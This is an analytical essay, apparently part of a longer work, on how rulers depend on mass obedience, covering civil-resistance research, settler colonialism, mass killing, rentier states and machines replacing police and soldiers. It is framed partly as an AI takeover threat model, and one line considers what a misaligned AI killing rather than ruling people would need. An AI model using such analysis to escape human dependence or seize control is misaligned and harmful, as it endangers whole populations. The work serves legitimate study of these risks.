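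Local collaborators can use their position to bargain. Tlaxcala kept partial self-government for the rest of the sixteenth century and sent delegations to Spain to defend it. The Spaniards broke many of their promises to their allies, but they could do so only gradually because they needed Indigenous soldiers for every new campaign. Former enemies who are hired, such as the Sons of Iraq, have similar leverage because they can go back to fighting if the pay stops.

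Rulers also depend on collaborators for information. Pizarro's men made a young Inca prince, Manco, their puppet emperor. In 1536 he secretly raised the army that besieged Cuzco, and neither the Spaniards nor their local spies noticed until it had almost reached them. According to Kokotajlo, Manco's forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements before the rebellion lost momentum. The Spaniards did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

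By the 1940s about half the members of the Indian Civil Service were Indian. In February 1946 some 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied. British commanders doubted that Indian troops would put down a general uprising, and Britain, exhausted by the war, had too few soldiers to replace them. It gave up India in August 1947.

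## Why rulers depend on mass obedience

Several political thinkers have argued that every ruler depends on the obedience of the ruled, as Britain did in India. In their view, a ruler's power consists largely of other people's compliance, so it disappears if enough of them stop complying.

### From La Boétie to Sharp

Around 1552, Étienne de la Boétie wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which asks why a million people put up with a single tyrant. The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he relies on his subjects to spy on and beat each other. La Boétie argued that they could free themselves without attacking him: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." He made an exception for nations that lose a war and are forced to obey, which would cover many military occupations.

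La Boétie also argued that people go on serving a tyrant because many of them profit from his rule. Five or six favourites share the tyrant's plunder, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more hold offices under the six hundred. By the end of the chain, almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would prefer to be free. La Boétie thought this chain protected a tyrant far better than his guards did, and noted that guards had killed more Roman emperors than they had saved.

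In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume was more precise about whose obedience has to be willing. Hume argued that the governed are always stronger than their governors, so government rests on opinion, meaning people's belief that it benefits them or has a right to rule. An emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his guards by their opinion. By this reasoning, a despot can rule against the wishes of nearly everyone as long as a much smaller armed group is content. Hume added that a tyrant can personally hurt very few people, so those who fear him are afraid of what they think others will do for him.

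In *On Violence* (1969), Hannah Arendt distinguished power from violence, which most writers had conflated. She defined power as people's ability to act together, which always requires numbers, whereas violence relies on weapons and, up to a point, does not require numbers. A gunman gets instant obedience, but only while he is pointing the gun. Armies have always had better weapons than crowds, but this advantage lasts only as long as soldiers are willing to fire. Arendt concluded that no government had ever relied on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and an invader immediately looks for local people to govern through.

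She thought that violence can destroy power, and she believed that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in "massacre and submission" if he had faced a Stalin or a Hitler.

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, the American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990) turned these ideas into a guide for resisters. He listed six sources of a ruler's power, all of which depend on cooperation.

| Source of power | What it consists of | How people can withdraw it |
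|---|---|---|
| Authority | Belief in the ruler's right to command | Stop treating orders as binding |
| Human resources | The people and organisations that obey and help | Resign, stay at home, ignore instructions |
| Skills and knowledge | What those people know how to do | Refuse expert work, or do it badly |
| Intangible factors | Habits of obedience, shared faith or ideology | Disobey openly, so that others see it is possible |
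| Material resources | Property, money, transport, communications | Strike, boycott, refuse to pay taxes |
| Sanctions | The punishments the ruler can inflict | Soldiers and police go slow or mutiny |

A ruler who loses the first five of Gene Sharp's six sources of power can still try to force people back to work, but that also takes helpers. Sharp observed that rulers need more help as their control becomes more extensive and detailed. He also warned that scattered refusals achieve little, because a ruler can deal with isolated people one at a time. Effective refusal usually comes from groups that can act independently, such as unions, churches, villages and professions.

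### Why people wait for one another

People may obey a government they all hate, because whoever disobeys first takes most of the risk. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person will join.

Suppose ten people have these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

The first person protests alone. Everyone else needs at least two others, so nobody joins. Now suppose one of the people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly angrier and will join a single protester:

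0, **1**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

The second person joins the first, two protesters are enough to bring out the third, and so on until all ten are in the street. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, a change that no opinion poll would detect.

The model also suggests how a small police force can control a large crowd. If the police arrest the person with a threshold of 3, the protest stops at three people, because the next person needs four. If they arrest the person who would protest first, the protest never begins. Rulers therefore get a lot of control from using informers and breaking up independent groups, because both keep people from learning how many others would join them. Arendt similarly thought that terror works best on people who are isolated from one another.

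The economist Timur Kuran added that people under a dictatorship lie about their views, so neither the ruler nor the ruled know the thresholds. He used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including those who led them. In East Germany, the weekly marches in Leipzig grew from a few thousand people in September to about 70,000 on 9 October, when the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kuran's explanation is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe a threshold until somebody acts on it.

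### Counting the campaigns

For a long time the evidence that mass refusal works consisted of striking examples. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. They classed each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and found that the nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent.

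The two political scientists expanded the work into a book in 2011. They found that nonviolent campaigns did about as well against repressive governments as against milder ones, according to *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021). This counts against the view that peaceful protest works only on gentle rulers like the British. The British were also not especially gentle. In Kenya, they responded to an armed revolt with killings, torture and prison camps.

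Part of the book's explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, from more parts of society, because joining a boycott takes less courage and fitness than joining a guerrilla band. Some of these people are likely to be relatives or neighbours of soldiers and officials. By the book's estimate, the largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60 percent chance of producing defections in the security forces.

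Soldiers can defect without changing their minds about politics. In the Philippines in 1986, protesters persuaded some of President Ferdinand Marcos's soldiers, while others gave way mainly because the crowd was so large, according to Martin and Varney (2003), in *Nonviolence theory*. In August 2024, after police had killed hundreds of protesters, Bangladesh's army declined to enforce a curfew against enormous crowds, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country.

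### The 3.5 percent figure

In 2013 Chenoweth pointed out that no campaign in the data had failed after at least 3.5 percent of the population took part in a single peak event. Activists soon began to treat this as a target. In a country of 30 million, that would be 1.05 million people, compared with the 600,000 security personnel that the old American planning rule would require.

Chenoweth has since published several cautions about the 3.5 percent figure. It describes past campaigns, which were not aiming for it, and a movement that gathers that share of the population for one day without wider support might well fail. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached it. Few campaigns of any kind have, so the figure is based on a small number of cases.

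Two known exceptions are the 1962 revolt in Brunei, which failed although about 4 percent of the population took part, and the uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011, which failed with more than 6 percent. British soldiers sent from Singapore helped save Brunei's ruler, and a Saudi-led force helped save Bahrain's. Bahrain's own security forces were mostly Sunni Muslims, many of them recruited abroad, while most of the population was Shia, so few protesters had relatives in the security forces.

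### Why campaigns now fail more often

Nonviolent campaigns have become more common but less successful. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Chenoweth used a longer list of 628 campaigns up to 2019. About 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 percent did after 2010. Only about 8 percent of violent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that the nonviolent success rate had halved again, to about one in six, in Chenoweth's figures for the first years of the 2020s. Those years include the pandemic and are too few to establish a trend.

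Chenoweth suggests several reasons why nonviolent campaigns now succeed less often. Campaigns have become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent in the 2010s. They also rely more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and other kinds of refusal that cost a government money. Social media make it easy to gather a crowd without first building an organisation that can hold it together, and they help the police identify protesters. Violent fringes have become more common, which may discourage others from joining and give soldiers a reason to stay loyal.

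Governments have also learned from one another's mistakes. They imprison organisers early, blame foreign conspiracies and avoid the public massacres that turn soldiers and bystanders against them. The effect of this learning is hard to separate from the other reasons, because arresting organisers also makes campaigns smaller.

### Disputes over the evidence

The political scientist Alexei Anisin thinks the original count overstated the success of nonviolent campaigns. He divided the campaigns into four groups instead of two, adding one for "unarmed violence" such as rioting and another for violence in response to repression. Purely nonviolent campaigns then did less well than Stephan and Chenoweth had found, and those with some unarmed or reactive violence did better. He also added campaigns from the nineteenth century, when a majority of violent campaigns succeeded.

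Onken and colleagues reply that Anisin's categories are no clearer than the old ones. He classed Madagascar's campaign of 1991–93 as unarmed violence, although news reports mentioned stone-throwing at only 2 percent of its 147 events. Large movements are also more likely to win and more likely to include some rioters, so the riots may not have helped. They also consider the nineteenth century a poor guide to the present, because rebels then could get rifles much like the army's but rebels now can't get its tanks and aircraft. In *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance*, Anisin (2021) defended the separate category and described how unarmed violence can lead to success. Nepal's uprising of September 2025 would be hard to place in either scheme. After police shot protesters, crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister resigned.

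Failed peaceful campaigns may also go unrecorded, because a failed boycott is less likely to make the news than a small civil war. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's eight main statistical models and simulated the effect of adding missing failures. On average, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough to overturn the main result. In three of the eight models, the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant even before any failures were added. The book had marked it as highly significant, but a footnote explained that the marks applied to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together.

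That footnote makes some sense, because if nonviolence works by drawing more people in, a model that holds the number of participants constant will hide much of its effect. But the models that included participation could use at most 163 campaigns, and the fullest model used 134, so the evidence is thinner than the figure of 323 suggests.

Onken and colleagues cite research suggesting that movements with wide support tend to choose nonviolence because they can draw large crowds, while those with little support take up arms. Popularity could then explain much of the gap in success rates between nonviolent and violent movements. That would weaken the case for nonviolence as a tactic, but not the older claim that rulers depend on mass obedience, since a ruler whom most people refuse to obey would still struggle to govern.

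### Whether obedience at gunpoint is consent

Sharp treats even frightened obedience as a kind of choice, because people can decide to accept the punishment for disobeying. This can make the theory true by definition. If everyone who obeys has consented, then a ruler who needs obedience needs consent, whether or not people could realistically withdraw it. A more useful version is that enough people can refuse together and face only consequences they are willing to bear. Whether this is true depends on how well they are organised and what the ruler is prepared to do.

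Martin (1989) objects in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* that dividing society into rulers and subjects leaves out most of what makes people obey. Factory workers could in principle walk out and produce for themselves, but the police would evict them from any premises they took over, and the owner could usually hire replacements. Many people also gain something from the system that exploits them. Martin still considers Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than the structural theories he compares it with, and thinks it works best where there is an obvious oppressor, as in a military occupation.

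Loyal troops from elsewhere can make local refusal much less effective. In June 1953 Soviet tanks put down an uprising in East Germany. In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, kept his troops there in barracks, and the East German government fell within weeks. East Germans were not obviously more willing to obey in 1953 than in 1989, but in 1953 their government could rely on soldiers who did not live among them.

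### When the ruler does not need those who refuse

Noncooperation puts pressure on a ruler only to the extent that the ruler needs what people withhold, just as a strike hurts an employer who needs the work done. Sharp himself says that refusal thwarts a ruler in proportion to how many people and institutions refuse and how much the ruler depends on them. His readers have paid more attention to the first factor than to the second.

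Suppose a province brings its ruler 100 a year and costs 30 to hold. If the whole 100 comes from the inhabitants' work and taxes, the ruler loses money once more than 70 percent of them stop contributing. If 90 comes from an oilfield with a foreign crew and only 10 from the inhabitants, the ruler still takes in three times what it spends even if all of them strike. The inhabitants could raise the cost of holding the province by blocking roads or sabotaging the pipeline, but not just by staying at home.

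Kosovo in the 1990s came close to the second case. After Serbia abolished the province's autonomy, it dismissed most ethnic Albanians from state jobs. Albanians, who made up the great majority of the population, responded with a thorough campaign of noncooperation. For years they boycotted Serbian elections, ran their own schools and clinics, and collected their own taxes. But the Serbian government mainly wanted the territory and had already decided to do without Albanian labour, so it could largely ignore the campaign. The deadlock ended only after an armed revolt, Serbian reprisals and a NATO bombing campaign in 1999.

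In 1989 the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung proposed a "great chain of nonviolence" as a way round the problem. According to the bibliography at civilresistance.info, the idea addresses the social and psychological distance between oppressors and oppressed. People whom the ruler will not listen to appeal to others closer to him, who may pass the pressure on until it reaches someone he cannot ignore. The Australian political scientist Ralph Summy argued that distance was only part of the problem, because a ruler can be as ruthless towards people from whom he needs nothing as towards people he considers less than human. Summy therefore argued that the chain has to end with someone on whom the ruler materially depends.

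Summy's examples include the Vietnam War. Vietnamese villagers had no leverage over the American government, but it depended on American voters and conscripts, many of whom turned against the war. He also thought that black people in the American South had little leverage over white southerners and won through northern allies who could press the federal government. This understates what they could do themselves. In Montgomery, Alabama, about three quarters of bus passengers were black, and their boycott of 1955–56 cost the bus company most of its income. But the city's buses stayed segregated until a federal court ruled against the practice, so the boycotters also needed outside help.

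In a 1985 study for the Dutch government, Alex Schmid listed ten conditions for defending a country without weapons, one of which was that the attacker must depend to some extent on the defenders or on one of their allies. He concluded that such a defence would fail against the Soviet Union, which he considered economically invulnerable. Martin and Varney answer that the Soviet Union soon collapsed, largely without outside pressure, so it was much weaker than Schmid believed. They also object that nobody requires armies to meet a list of conditions before relying on them. Both objections are fair, but neither shows that the attacker's dependence is unnecessary. The Soviet government depended on its own officials, soldiers and republics, and it fell when they stopped obeying.

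Populations can also depend on their rulers. Martin points out that a community that can feed and shelter itself without much outside help is better placed to resist. One that gets its food, power and water through systems the ruler controls may have to give in first, even if the ruler would eventually miss its labour. The outcome of a long general strike therefore depends partly on which side runs out of supplies first.

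Rulers can deliberately reduce their dependence on the population by bringing in workers from elsewhere, living off minerals, or expelling people who refuse to obey. But a ruler who wants nothing from the population still needs guards and must keep them willing to serve, as Hume observed. The only development Arendt could think of that would change this was robot soldiers, which might let one man destroy anyone he pleased by pressing a button.

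## Conquerors and rulers who did not need the population

Some rulers have wanted only a territory or its minerals and had little use for the people who lived there. No ruler has yet had the robot soldiers that Arendt imagined, but these cases are the closest precedent for conquering a territory without governing its people.

### Settlers who wanted land

Historians of settler colonialism distinguish two kinds of colony. In one, the colonisers live off the labour of the native population. In the other, they want the land, and they try to eliminate the native population and take its place. The distinction comes largely from the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe, who restated it in *The Settler Complex* (2013). Elimination includes killing, expulsion and assimilation, as when Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families to raise them as white.

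According to Wolfe, colonists usually first tried to get the natives to work for them, but in most industries they soon gave up. They did not want to depend on people they were trying to get rid of. Native workers could also escape to relatives nearby, and many died of diseases the colonists had brought. The colonists still needed workers, so they imported slaves, convicts or indentured labourers. Queensland's sugar planters shipped in Pacific islanders to avoid relying on local Aboriginal people. The founder of New Orleans proposed trading local Native people for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean, because each group would find it harder to run away in a strange place.

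The Dutch needed the Javanese to grow crops, but the British in Tasmania had little need of the local population. Johannes van den Bosch, who had owned a plantation in Java, described the land around it as an empty wilderness (Zwiers 2025, *Settler Colonialism as a Structure?*). But as governor-general from 1830 he made Javanese villages grow coffee, sugar and indigo for the government, and Javanese nobles and village heads took a percentage for organising the work. By the 1850s the system supplied about a third of the Dutch state's revenue. In Tasmania, the British wanted pasture for sheep, and convicts did most of the work.

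| | Java, about 1850 | Tasmania, about 1830 |
|---|---|---|
| Native population | about 9.5 million | a few hundred, from perhaps 5,000 in 1803 |
| Colonists | fewer than 20,000 | about 24,000 |
| Main workforce | Javanese villagers | convicts |
| Force | about 20,000 soldiers for the whole Dutch East Indies | 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers in one operation |
| Force per native inhabitant | about 1 for every 500 | about 7 for each person |
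| Native population later | about 28 million in 1900 | 47 people left in the government's settlement in 1847 |

In October and November 1830, after years of killing on both sides, the colonial governor of Tasmania sent 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. The men captured two people and killed two.

Differences in population and disease explain part of the contrast. The Dutch could not have replaced millions of Javanese with settlers, whereas the Tasmanians were few and had no immunity to European diseases. The Dutch were not gentle with the Javanese, even though they needed their labour. Around 200,000 Javanese died in a revolt and its suppression between 1825 and 1830, and a famine around 1850 killed tens of thousands in districts that were growing crops for export.

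Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, collects historians' objections to a sharp division between the two kinds. Many scholars in the field count a place as a settler colony only if settlers became a majority and gained independence. This definition excludes French Algeria, where settlers remained a minority, and makes elimination look more reliably successful than it was. Settlers also disagreed among themselves. In Palestine before 1948, Jewish owners of large farms employed tens of thousands of Palestinians because they could pay them less, and the Zionist labour movement criticised them for it.

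German South West Africa, now Namibia, had both kinds of coloniser. In 1904 General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops to shoot Herero men and drive the women and children into the desert. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had objected that the colony needed the Herero as herders and labourers. Berlin cancelled the order after about two months, far too late for most of the Herero, and the chancellor gave damage to the economy as one of his reasons. The army then put the survivors into camps and made them work. Of perhaps 80,000 Herero, about 15,000 remained in the colony in 1911, and settlers complained of a labour shortage.

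### Killing in place of control

Some governments have killed civilians on a huge scale because they could not control them. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004) tried to explain why this happens in some wars and not others by comparing 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. They defined mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 civilians within five years. The title of their paper, *Draining the Sea*, refers to Mao Zedong's comparison of guerrillas to fish and the people to the sea they swim in.

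"Draining the Sea" (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) argues that mass killing is often a calculated military strategy against guerrillas who rely on civilians for supplies. A government that can't find the guerrillas may attack their supporters instead. The paper finds that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in others, and much more likely in those where the guerrillas had strong civilian support or seriously threatened the government. Forced resettlement, as in Algeria, also serves to cut guerrillas off from civilian support, with fewer deaths.

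In the early 1980s, Guatemala's army destroyed hundreds of Maya villages in areas where left-wing guerrillas had support. A UN-backed truth commission later estimated that more than 200,000 people had died or disappeared in the whole war, and attributed 93 percent of the violations it recorded to the state and its allies. To help it, the army forced about 900,000 men, more than a tenth of the population, into village patrols that watched their neighbours and sometimes took part in massacres.

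The main weakness of the statistics is that killing can create support for guerrillas, so some popular insurgencies may have become popular because of the massacres. *Civilized Barbarism*, an article on colonial violence, criticises the study for pooling colonial wars with civil wars and wars between states. Colonial rulers may have had their own reasons for attacking civilians, which an average over all wars would hide.

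### Whether indiscriminate violence ends resistance

Most researchers have thought that indiscriminate violence backfires. Kalyvas's review drew on about 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which it provoked more resistance. The usual explanation is that people who may be killed whether or not they help the insurgents lose little by joining them and may gain some protection. Kalyvas allowed for exceptions where insurgents are too weak to protect anyone.

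It is hard to tell from individual cases whether reprisals increase resistance. German soldiers destroyed the Russian village of Liakhovo during the Second World War after partisans attacked a convoy, and the number of partisan bands in the region later rose from 39 to 74. But partisan activity was growing in many places, and nobody knows how many bands there would have been if the Germans had spared the village.

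Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found a better test in Chechnya. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian artillery hit 73 of the 147 towns and villages within range of two bases, killing at least 265 people. Most of the fire followed a doctrine of shelling at random, and much of the rest came from drunk or careless soldiers, so the choice of villages was close to random. Lyall matched shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled, and compared insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

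Attacks fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages, and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The additional decline in the shelled villages was about half an attack per strike, or 24 percent of their earlier level. He found no sign that the attacks had moved to neighbouring villages. Attacks may have fallen because residents blamed the insurgents for drawing fire and pressed them to stop.

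This is strong evidence against the view that indiscriminate violence always strengthens an insurgency, at least within three months. It does not show that shelling can replace an occupying army. Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers committed to Chechnya, which had about a million people, a troop density around four times the old American planning figure. Lyall also warns against drawing conclusions about who wins a war, and calls such attacks morally abhorrent.

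Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, tries to reconcile the conflicting findings. He argues that government violence increases resistance up to a threshold and reduces it beyond that point, once rebels lose supporters faster than they can replace them. In his account, a government with poor information has to use more violence to reach the threshold, because most of it hits the wrong people.

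He counted government operations and rebel attacks in Chechen districts month by month from 2000 to 2012. One model predicts less than one rebel attack in the month after a month with no government operations, 18 after a month with 100 operations, and less than one again after a month with 250. He found a similar rise and fall in most of the 71 countries he checked. Countries with many secret police agencies tended to reach the turning point at a lower level of violence.

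The rise in these results is more convincing than the fall. The average district had only 17 operations a month, so few observations come from months with very many operations. Another of his models predicts 297 rebel attacks a month just below the threshold, although no district recorded more than 64. His count of operations also includes arrests and searches, which take a lot of police. If the fall is real, it may be partly the result of a large security force using means other than killing.

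The effects over several years are also uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018) quotes a study of civil wars between 1946 and 2006, which found that peace lasted longer where the government had carried out mass killing during the war. This may be because governments that can kill on that scale are stronger, though the researchers tried to adjust for this.

Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* examines the Boer War of 1899–1902 as a case in which indiscriminate violence defeated guerrillas. Downes thinks such violence works best against a small population in a limited area with no outside help. The British burned about 30,000 farmhouses and put Boer civilians in camps, where about 28,000 died, most of them children. At least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate camps. Britain still needed about 250,000 soldiers against the last 20,000 or so Boer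 fighters, and the peace treaty promised the Boers self-government and money to rebuild. By 1910 a former Boer general was prime minister of South Africa.

### Rulers who live on oil

A ruler who depends on taxes has a reason to bargain with taxpayers, but oil income weakens that reason. Saudi Arabia's state oil company employs roughly 75,000 people in a country of about 35 million, yet oil has usually supplied more than half of the government's revenue. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy popularised the term "rentier state" in 1970 for governments that live on such income, known as rent, instead of taxing their people's work.

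The theory predicts that these rulers will tax little and make few concessions. They can buy off opponents with jobs and subsidies, and pay police to deal with the rest. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries, using data from 1971 to 1997, and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic. His finding became part of the "resource curse", the broader claim that natural wealth harms a country's politics and economy.

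But many oil producers were undemocratic before anyone found oil. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some back to 1800, and found that increases in oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the money. Ross and Andersen used the same data and found that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980.

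The reply makes sense, because oil can free a ruler from the population only if the ruler gets the money. But it narrows the theory to a few decades and a few dozen countries. Oil probably helps existing dictators stay in power, but the evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in 2015 that oil protected dictators mainly from rivals within the elite, partly by paying for larger armies.

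Rulers who don't need their people's work have treated them in very different ways. Kuwait gave its citizens free health care, schooling and government jobs, while most of the country's workers were foreigners whom it could deport. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person in the 2000s, but most of its people stayed poor. Some writers on AI expect automation to produce a similar "intelligence curse" across whole economies.

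*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) presents a model in which a group in power is more likely to massacre its rivals if there is a lot of resource income to share and the victims' labour produces little. Data on countries and ethnic groups support the link with income from oil, gas and diamonds. But most oil states have never committed mass killings, so resource income can only be one cause among several.

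People whose work a ruler does not need can still do damage. In the late 2000s, a few thousand militants in the Niger Delta cut Nigeria's oil production by roughly a quarter. They complained that the region got pollution from the oil but little of the money. The army failed to stop them. In 2009 the government offered an amnesty and began paying monthly allowances, eventually to about 30,000 people.

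### The work of removing people

Rulers with little use for a population have generally conceded less to it and been more willing to expel or kill its members, though Java and Kuwait show that this pattern does not always hold. Such rulers still needed manpower. The rounded figures below compare the size of the force used in three campaigns with the number of people it was used against.

| Campaign | People targeted | Force | Force per 1,000 people |
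|---|---|---|---|
| United States, removal of the Cherokee, 1838 | 16,000 | 7,000 | 440 |
| Germany, war on the Herero and Nama, 1904–08 | 100,000 | 15,000 | 150 |
| Soviet Union, deportation of the Chechens and Ingush, 1944 | 500,000 | 120,000 | 240 |

These densities are 7 to 22 times the old American planning figure of 20 per 1,000, but the forces did not have to stay as long. If the 7,000 soldiers spent three months removing the Cherokee, they put in 1,750 soldier-years. Garrisoning 16,000 people at 20 per 1,000 would take 320 soldiers, who would reach the same total in about five and a half years. Removal may therefore take less labour than occupation for a ruler who means to keep the land for good and can spare a large force for a short time.

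Removing a population saves manpower only if the removal is complete. According to a count quoted by Wolfe, the United States uprooted some 70,000 people, including the Cherokee, from the South-East to make room for white settlers and slave plantations. The Seminole of Florida, who numbered perhaps 5,000, fought back. More than 30,000 soldiers and militiamen served against them over seven years, and several hundred Seminole were still in Florida when the army gave up in 1842. The Soviet government let the deported Chechens return from 1957, and by 1994 Russia was at war with them.

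Conquerors and rulers who removed populations often relied on people who knew the area or the victims. Creek warriors fought the Seminole, and in 1944 Soviet officials planned to use thousands of civilians from neighbouring Dagestan and Ossetia. Schayegh notes that settler governments in Australia and the United States used native police. A misaligned AI that set out to kill people instead of ruling them would need some replacement for such helpers.

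In Tasmania, Aboriginal helpers were more effective than the line of 2,200 men. Between 1830 and 1834 a builder and lay preacher named George Augustus Robinson travelled the island with a small party of Aboriginal guides, who found the remaining groups and helped him persuade them to surrender. The government exiled about 200 people to Flinders Island, where most of them died, and sent the guides there too.

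## Replacing soldiers, police and workers with machines

Machines already do part of the work of controlling a population. This work consists of watching people, identifying opponents, deciding what to do about them, arresting or fighting them, guarding places, running an administration and keeping the economy going. Machines have progressed much further in watching and identifying people than in physical tasks, and nobody has yet built the robot soldiers that Arendt imagined.

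| Task | What machines do in late 2026 | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Record faces, vehicles and phones across whole cities | Installing and repairing equipment, covering places without sensors |
| Identifying | Match a face or number plate to a name | Finding out whom a person secretly supports |
| Deciding | Rank suspects and recommend targets | Approving the choice, sometimes only as a formality |
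| Arresting or fighting | Kill from the air, and occasionally attack on the ground under remote control | Nearly all arrests and searches, and most holding of ground |
| Guarding | Raise an alarm | Responding to it |
| Administering | Draft documents, check claims, sort cases | Settling disputes, visiting people, taking responsibility |
| Producing | Repeat set tasks in factories | Most farming, building, repair and care |

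### Cameras and databases

Watching a population used to take almost as many people as occupying it. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers for 16 million inhabitants, which together came to about 17 per 1,000. Cameras and phones now gather some of the same information with far fewer people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces how six AI systems came into use under democratic and authoritarian governments. One of them, a network of number-plate cameras run by the private company Flock Safety, covers more than 6,000 American cities.

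The Moscow metro introduced facial recognition so that passengers could pay with their faces. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Some past protesters also reported being arrested shortly before major holidays, before any protest had begun. With the system, the police don't have to search a city of some 13 million people to find someone, but an officer still has to make the arrest.

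In Xinjiang, in western China, the police combine biometric and medical records with data on people's locations, messages and utility use, mainly to control the Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. Only the data collection is technically advanced. Sania and colleagues report that the system uses simple rules to select people to detain, and that officials can enter information themselves, such as who has donated to a mosque. China also hired heavily there. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted around 100,000 security jobs advertised in roughly a year from the summer of 2016, about four for every 1,000 inhabitants.

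### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that surveillance AI reduces unrest comes from across China, including Xinjiang. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from news reports between 2014 and 2020. They also found 28,023 contracts, among nearly three million government contracts, in which security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms.

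Police buy more facial recognition after unrest, so comparing places with and without it would be misleading. The economists instead had an algorithm search 18 weather measurements, such as rainfall and wind speed, for combinations that predicted unrest in a prefecture, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition.

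Police AI reduced the effect of weather on unrest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI contracts, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies) in unrest-prone weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture whose stock of contracts was one standard deviation above average, the same change in weather raised unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was about half where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals.

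Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is direct evidence of machines replacing patrols, but a planner cannot use it to estimate how many officers one contract saves.

The study's design accounts better for when unrest happened than for which prefectures bought AI. Those that bought a lot may have differed in other ways, although Beraja and colleagues found no similar effect from past unrest or from local officials' career incentives. The main estimate was also fairly imprecise. Most importantly, the incidents were protests, demands and threats, so the study provides little evidence about armed insurgents who can hide among a population. Beraja and colleagues do not believe that China's stability has so far rested mainly on AI.

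One study found that spending on repression funds better tools. Firms that won a security contract in a place with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, including products for ordinary customers.

### Choosing targets

In Gaza, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. The army said that analysts checked each target against international law and its own rules. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent about 20 seconds on a name, to confirm that the target was male. At that pace, one analyst could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour day. With the reported error rate of 10 percent, about 144 of them would be wrong.

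Lavender greatly reduced the labour needed to choose targets, but it did not solve the problem of identifying militants. It counted frequent changes of phone or address as signs of a militant, although these are common among civilians in a war. A ruler that uses such a system to avoid indiscriminate violence may instead carry out that violence faster.

British police are more cautious with facial recognition. Thirteen forces use vans that scan passers-by for suspects, and officers have wide discretion over what to do with a match.

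### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has gone furthest in using machines where soldiers would die. Its ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, or about 1,000 a day, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The vast majority were simple supply runs. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 of the robots in the first seven months of the year (UNITED24 Media, *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*).

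*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in one assault brigade, about 95 percent of ground-robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations and 2 percent are combat. Another unit uses robots for up to 90 percent of its deliveries. The robots cross the last few kilometres to the front, where drones attack almost anything that moves. Six were destroyed on the way to a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and a seventh brought him back alive.

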